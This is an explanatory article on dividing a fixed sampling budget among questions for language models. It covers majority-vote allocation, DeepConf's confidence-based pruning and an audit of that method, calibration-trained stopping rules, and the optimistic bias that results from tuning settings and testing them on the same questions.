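Suppose a user has 30 runs to divide among three questions and returns the most common answer to each. On an easy question, the model gives the right answer on 98% of runs and the same wrong answer on the rest. On a contested question, it gives the right answer on 50% of runs, one wrong answer on 30%, and another wrong answer on 20%. On a misleading question, it gives the same wrong answer on 90% of runs and the right answer on 10%.

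An even split gives each question ten runs. An adaptive rule might start with three runs on each, stop where all three agree, and use the remaining runs where they don't. Most often, the runs will agree on the easy question and the misleading one and disagree on the contested one, which then gets 24 runs in total. The table shows the chance that the vote is right for each number of runs. The last column is for a user who somehow knows which questions are misleading.

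| Question | Even split | Stopping on agreement | Ideal allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 runs, 100% | 3 runs, 99.9% | 3 runs, 99.9% |
| Contested | 10 runs, 71.5% | 24 runs, 85.1% | 26 runs, 86.3% |
| Misleading | 10 runs, 0.1% | 3 runs, 2.8% | 1 run, 10% |
| Expected right answers | 1.72 | 1.88 | 1.96 |

The adaptive rule does better on the contested question and almost as well on the easy one. However, it can stop too soon, because the first three runs on the contested question agree by chance 16% of the time, and more than a fifth of those agreements are on a wrong answer.

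On the misleading question, the first three runs all give the wrong answer 73% of the time. The user then sees the same unanimous agreement as on the easy question, so they have no warning that the answer is wrong, and they return it. A longer vote would converge on the same wrong answer, so stopping early does not cause the error.

Stopping early does cause errors when software can check the answers, because the user then needs only one right answer among the runs. Ten runs on the misleading question include a right answer 65% of the time, compared with 27% for three runs. With a checker, the even split solves 2.65 questions on average, and stopping on agreement solves 2.27. The user would do better to stop on each question when the checker accepts an answer, whether or not the runs agree. That would typically take one run on the easy question and two on the contested one. The remaining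 27 runs would solve the misleading question 94% of the time.

### The best allocation for voting

Li and Long worked out how to divide runs between questions when the final answers come from majority votes. Take a question on which the right answer leads. Let p_c be its probability, p_w the probability of the most common wrong answer, and m the number of possible answers. By the same kind of bound as in the section on agreement, the chance of a wrong vote after b runs is at most (m − 1)·e^(−sb), where

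s = −log[1 − (√p_c − √p_w)²]

Minimising the average of this bound over all questions gives the allocation

b = max{1, (1/s) · log[(m − 1)s/λ]}

The user chooses one value of λ for all questions so that the total fits the budget. One more run would then reduce the bound by about the same amount on every question that gets more than one run. If a wrong answer leads or ties for the lead, the question gets a single run.

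In the example, s is 1.27 for the easy question and 0.026 for the contested one. Setting λ to 0.026 gives the easy question 3 runs, the contested one 26, and the misleading one the remaining run. The rule therefore gives the most runs to contested questions whose leading answer is right. It also gives a single run to questions where the right answer is barely ahead, because separating the top two answers would take too many runs.

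The exact numbers deserve some caution because the rule minimises a bound on the error rather than the error itself. For the contested question with 26 runs, the bound is above 100%, but the actual chance of a wrong vote is 14%.

### Why a user can't follow this rule without labels

To apply the rule, a user has to know whether the leading answer is right, and counting votes can't show this. If the right answer to the contested question were the one with a probability of 30%, the runs would look the same, but using 24 runs on that question would lower the chance that the vote picks the right answer from 30% to below 15%.

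Graded answers to similar questions might show that answers with 90% agreement are right nine times in ten. This would help in deciding how far to trust such answers on average, but not in identifying which new questions were answered wrongly.

Li and Long also tested a version that needs no marked answers. It makes three runs on each question, estimates the probabilities from the vote counts, and assumes that the leading answer is right. They ran it with Qwen2.5-7B on 659 school-level word problems from GSM8K. With a target of nine runs per question, it used 6% fewer tokens than nine runs on every question and made 42 errors, compared with 44. With a target of five, its error rate was 8.0%, compared with 7.0% for an even split, because the first three runs had used up most of the budget.

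A simpler rule saved much more. It stops when the leading answer is three votes ahead or after nine runs. On the other 660 problems, it used 21% of the tokens needed for 17 runs on every question and had the same error rate, 7.3%. Nine runs on every question also had a 7.3% error rate, though, and the rule saved about 60% of the tokens compared with that.

### How DeepConf works

The rules above determine whether to start another run. DeepConf, the method in *Deep Think with Confidence*, can also stop a run partway through. It handles each question as follows.

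1. At every token, it computes a token confidence from the probabilities P(j) of the k most likely next tokens: C = −(1/k) · Σ_j log P(j). With k = 2, probabilities of 99% and 1% give 2.3, while 50% and 50% give 0.7. A higher value means that the model strongly favours one token. The result isn't a probability and can be greater than 1.
2. It averages token confidence over the latest 2,048 tokens. The score of a chain is the lowest such average anywhere in it, so one long uncertain stretch is enough to give a low score.
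3. It completes 16 warm-up chains and uses their scores to set a threshold. The aggressive version, DeepConf-low, sets the threshold so that only the top 10% of warm-up chains would pass. The cautious version, DeepConf-high, lets 90% pass.
4. It generates more chains and stops any whose running average falls below the threshold. Stopped chains don't vote.
5. It takes a vote among the surviving chains, weighted by confidence. Sampling ends when one answer has 95% of the total weight or the budget runs out.

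The table compares DeepConf with an ordinary majority vote among 512 complete chains. Each figure is an average over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | DeepConf-low, tokens saved | DeepConf-low, accuracy | DeepConf-high, tokens saved | DeepConf-high, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 70% | +4.4 points | 41% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | +1.3 points | 36% | +0.5 points |
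| gpt-oss-120b | 78% | 0.0 points | 44% | +0.1 points |

The largest saving in a single test was 84.7%, with gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025. DeepConf-low was more accurate than the ordinary vote in eight of the 12 tests and less accurate in three, by less than a point each time.

The baseline, a vote among 512 chains, uses many tokens, and a user could save tokens just by sampling fewer chains. The paper addresses this for DeepSeek-8B by varying the budget, and reports that DeepConf-low used 63% fewer tokens than an ordinary vote of the same accuracy. Some of that saving probably comes from the last step, which ends sampling once the vote is nearly decided. An ordinary vote could also stop early, as the three-vote rule does.

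DeepConf is best suited to large budgets because its warm-up takes 16 full chains, which is half of a 32-chain budget. It is also vulnerable to overconfidence, because its threshold keeps wrong chains if they are the ones the model is most confident in. The paper calls this a key limitation.

### An audit of the DeepConf score

DeepConf treats a low confidence score as a sign of bad reasoning. Mallappa (2026) argued in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* that the score mostly measures chain length. The audit used a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model, which wrote 16 chains for each of 200 problems from MATH-500 and 300 from GSM8K.

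The table shows the probability that a correct chain ranks above an incorrect chain for the same question. For the last row, Mallappa regressed the score on the logarithm of chain length and ranked the chains by their residuals.

| Ranking | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest chain first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

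With the effect of length removed, the score was no better than chance on either set. Length itself is informative because shorter chains were more often right.

The score depends on length because it is a minimum. A long chain contains more stretches of 2,048 tokens than a short one, so its least confident stretch tends to have a lower average, just as the coldest day of a year is usually colder than the coldest day of a month. The effect persists because confidence drifts slowly along a chain. If confidence varied independently from token to token, averaging over so many tokens would nearly remove the effect. As MATH-500 chains grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, their lowest average fell by 0.74. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens within each chain, the drop was only 0.15.

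Mallappa also simulated early stopping, with four warm-up chains and 12 that the rule could stop. On MATH-500, at 70% of the compute used by all 16 chains, voting with fewer chains was right 90.8% of the time and stopping chains with the 2,048-token average was right 88.7% of the time, a difference of about four problems. On GSM8K, all the confidence-based rules were within 0.6 points of sampling fewer chains.

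### How far the audit tests the original claim

The audit's chains were much shorter than the ones DeepConf was designed for. They averaged 3,761 tokens on MATH-500 and 2,081 on GSM8K, while DeepSeek-8B's chains on AIME 2025 averaged about 26,000, judging by the reported total. Among the audit's chains that reached an answer, 44% on MATH-500 and 75% on GSM8K were shorter than a single window. The score of such a chain is its average confidence over the whole chain, so it doesn't isolate a low-confidence stretch.

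There was also little room for improvement on MATH-500. The majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems, and at least one of the 16 chains was right on 92.5%, so even perfect selection would have gained only half a percentage point. On GSM8K, it would have gained seven. Mallappa accepts that the results don't show that the method would fail with larger models and harder problems.

The link between length and the minimum should still matter for long chains, which contain many more windows. But it can't explain all the results in *Deep Think with Confidence*. Another of the paper's scores averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, so it doesn't involve a minimum. Keeping the top 10% of DeepSeek-8B's chains by this score raised accuracy on one competition set from 69.6% to 83.9%, about four more problems out of 30. Shorter chains might score higher on this measure too, for other reasons.

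The audit therefore casts more doubt on the explanation for DeepConf's results than on the results themselves. To settle the matter, researchers could rerun the larger models and compare DeepConf with keeping the shortest chains and with an ordinary vote that stops once the winner is decided.

### Training a model to guide sampling

Dividing a budget between questions requires a different kind of confidence from choosing between answers to one question. In an example from *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a model makes two guesses at one question and three at another, and one guess at each question is right. It assigns 50% confidence to each of the two guesses and a third to each of the three. These confidence levels are perfectly calibrated and show which question is harder, but they don't show which guess is right. *SCATR* (2026) addresses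 the choice between answers by training a small scoring model on the main model's activations, typically using a few hundred problems with marked answers.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, trained a model to estimate its confidence without using answers marked right or wrong. The model answers each training question many times and gives every answer a P(True) score. The target confidence for an answer is its share of the total score, so answers the model repeats get high targets. The model then learns to predict this target from a single answer. For a new question, the user samples answers until one has a confidence above a threshold.

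With an average of 16 runs per question, this rule raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, from 81.0% to 83.6%. The baseline made all the runs and returned the answer with the highest confidence. The later conference version, *CaTS*, gives the same final figure but a baseline of 73.7%, so the gain looks much larger. An ordinary majority vote in the earlier version also scored 81.0%, so 2.6 points is the better estimate of a user's gain. Across three models and three question sets, the rule beat an ordinary vote by an average of only 0.7 points.

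Training the confidence contributed little to this. When Huang and colleagues used the untrained model's confidence scores, accuracy was at most 0.6 points lower in eight of nine tests and six points lower in the ninth. Yet the training had greatly reduced calibration error. For Qwen2.5-7B on MathQA, ECE fell from 62 points to 19, while AUROC went from 0.725 to 0.698. If the user sets the threshold to allow a certain average number of runs, only the order of the scores matters, so correcting their level has no effect.

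Calibration matters more when a rule adds up confidence across runs. In *Scaling with Confidence*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. Besides the usual reward for right answers, the model received a bonus if it stated confidence above 5 when right, or at most 5 when wrong, and received a penalty otherwise. A third term rewarded right answers to questions the original model had always failed, and penalised wrong answers to questions it had always solved. A right answer earned the same bonus at 6 as at 10, so this reward does not directly teach the model when to use each level.

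Their sampling rule adds up the stated confidence behind each answer and divides by 10. If c₁ is the highest total and c₂ the second highest, sampling stops when the following quantity is large enough:

∫₀^½ x^(c₂) (1 − x)^(c₁) dx / ∫₀¹ x^(c₂) (1 − x)^(c₁) dx

When every run gives the same answer, c₂ is zero and the formula simplifies to 1 − 0.5^(c₁ + 1). Three matching answers, each with a confidence of 9, give 0.92, and three with a confidence of 3 give 0.73. With a threshold of 0.9, the user would stop in the first case and continue in the second.

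Overconfidence can remove the rule's advantage. If a model always states 10, c₁ and c₂ are just the numbers of votes, and the rule becomes Adaptive-Consistency, an older rule that ignores stated confidence. In the experiments, the new rule gained little with a model that hadn't been through the calibration training.

With the trained model, the new rule matched the accuracy of a 64-run vote with far fewer runs.

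| Questions | Majority vote | Adaptive-Consistency | Confidence-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | 64 runs | 13.7 runs | 10.9 runs |
| Other text questions | 64 runs | 12.9 runs | 5.2 runs |
| Questions with images | 64 runs | 15.2 runs | 7.1 runs |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the twelvefold reduction in runs on text questions. Counting votes alone reduced runs fivefold on these questions, and adding confidence cut the remaining runs by 60%. On questions like those used in training, adding confidence cut the remaining runs by only 20%. The researchers acknowledge that the new rule has little advantage with a budget below eight runs.

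The rule directed compute to questions that could benefit from it. On text questions where it stopped within four runs, increasing the vote to 64 runs changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. On the other text questions, the increase raised accuracy from 49.0% to 54.5%, which still left almost half the answers wrong.

### Learning when to end a chain

A user can also save tokens by ending a single chain once further reasoning is unlikely to change the answer. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this with probes trained on the model's activations. At each step, a probe estimates the chance that stopping now would give the same answer as using the full token budget, and reasoning stops when the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers set the threshold on separate questions using Learn then Test, a statistical procedure meant to keep the rate of premature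 stops below a chosen limit.

On questions similar to the training data, the method maintained accuracy while using up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens. On three other question sets, the largest saving was about 20%, and in the worst case the method did no better than a plain token cap.

Wu and colleagues also considered predicting whether the current answer is right. That requires answers marked right or wrong, and a model that waits for a right answer may never stop on questions it can't solve. Predicting whether the answer will change avoids both problems. But under this approach, if a model reaches a wrong answer after 1,000 tokens and would still give it after 10,000, stopping at 1,000 counts as a success.

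Stopping as soon as a model is confident can be much more harmful. Under a rule called DEER, the model gives a trial answer partway through its reasoning and stops if it assigns that answer a high probability. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, tested DEER on an eight-billion-parameter Nemotron model. On graduate-level science questions, it cut tokens by 22% and lowered accuracy from 52.5% to 49.8%. On two programming tests, it cut tokens by about 85%, but accuracy fell from 44.2% to 17.4% on one and from 89.7% to 47.1% on the other. The model was confident in its programs long before they could pass the tests.

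Hosseini and colleagues propose a method without a stopping rule. They paused reasoning chains at intermediate points, asked for a trial answer, and recorded the average probability of its tokens. They then trained the model to state that probability as a percentage. The training used 600 competition problems and did not reward shorter chains. Four models trained this way used 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average, and their average accuracy changed by about a percentage point or less.

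It isn't clear why learning to state confidence makes chains shorter. A control experiment suggests that the content of the training matters. When the researchers shuffled the confidence figures between examples, one model's chains stayed the same length and another's became 4% longer. Training on whether each trial answer was right saved fewer tokens than training on the model's own probabilities. But those probabilities can be high for wrong answers, so training on them can't be expected to correct overconfidence.

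### Tuning and testing on the same questions

All these methods require the user to choose settings, such as a threshold, a window length or a maximum number of runs. If a user tries many settings on one set of marked questions and reports the best result, that result will be too optimistic. Suppose 25 settings all have a true error rate of 5%, and the user tests each on 150 questions. If the results are independent, the best setting will typically make only three errors, an apparent error rate of 2%.

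Li and Long measured this bias using GPT-4.1 mini's recorded answers to GSM8K problems. They compared 25 recipes, each a combination of prompt, temperature and rule for how many runs to make. In each of 3,000 random splits, they chose the recipe with the fewest errors on 150 problems and used a standard 95% formula to calculate an upper limit on its error rate. The recipe's error rate on the remaining problems exceeded this limit in 22.5% of splits, instead of the expected 5% or so. With only four or five recipes to choose from, it exceeded the limit in 8% to 9% of splits.

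The reported savings of some adaptive methods may have a similar bias. For example, Yang, Yuan and colleagues adjusted the thresholds of both adaptive rules until they matched the accuracy of the 64-run vote. A user would have to choose a threshold before seeing the answers, so might need more runs or get lower accuracy.

The simplest remedy is to test the chosen recipe once on new questions. Li and Long offer an alternative for users who can't spare any. Before looking at the data, the user gives each recipe a a weight P(a), with the weights adding up to 1. If a recipe has an observed error rate of L̂ on n questions, then with 95% probability its true error rate L satisfies

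L̂ · log(L̂/L) + (1 − L̂) · log[(1 − L̂)/(1 − L)] ≤ [log(1/P(a)) + log(2√n · n(n + 1)/0.05)] / n

This holds whichever recipe the user picks and whenever they stop collecting data. With equal weights, considering 25 recipes instead of four raises log(1/P(a)) from 1.4 to 3.2, a small increase compared with the other logarithm, which is about 20 when n is 659.

The disadvantage is that the guaranteed limit on the error rate is loose. For the best of four recipes on 659 problems, the limit was 10.9%, while the observed error rate was 3.9%. A different method for a fixed list of recipes lowered the limit to 6.7%. Both limits are guaranteed only if future questions come from the same source as the marked ones, so neither would apply if a user tuned a stopping rule on school mathematics and then used it on research problems.
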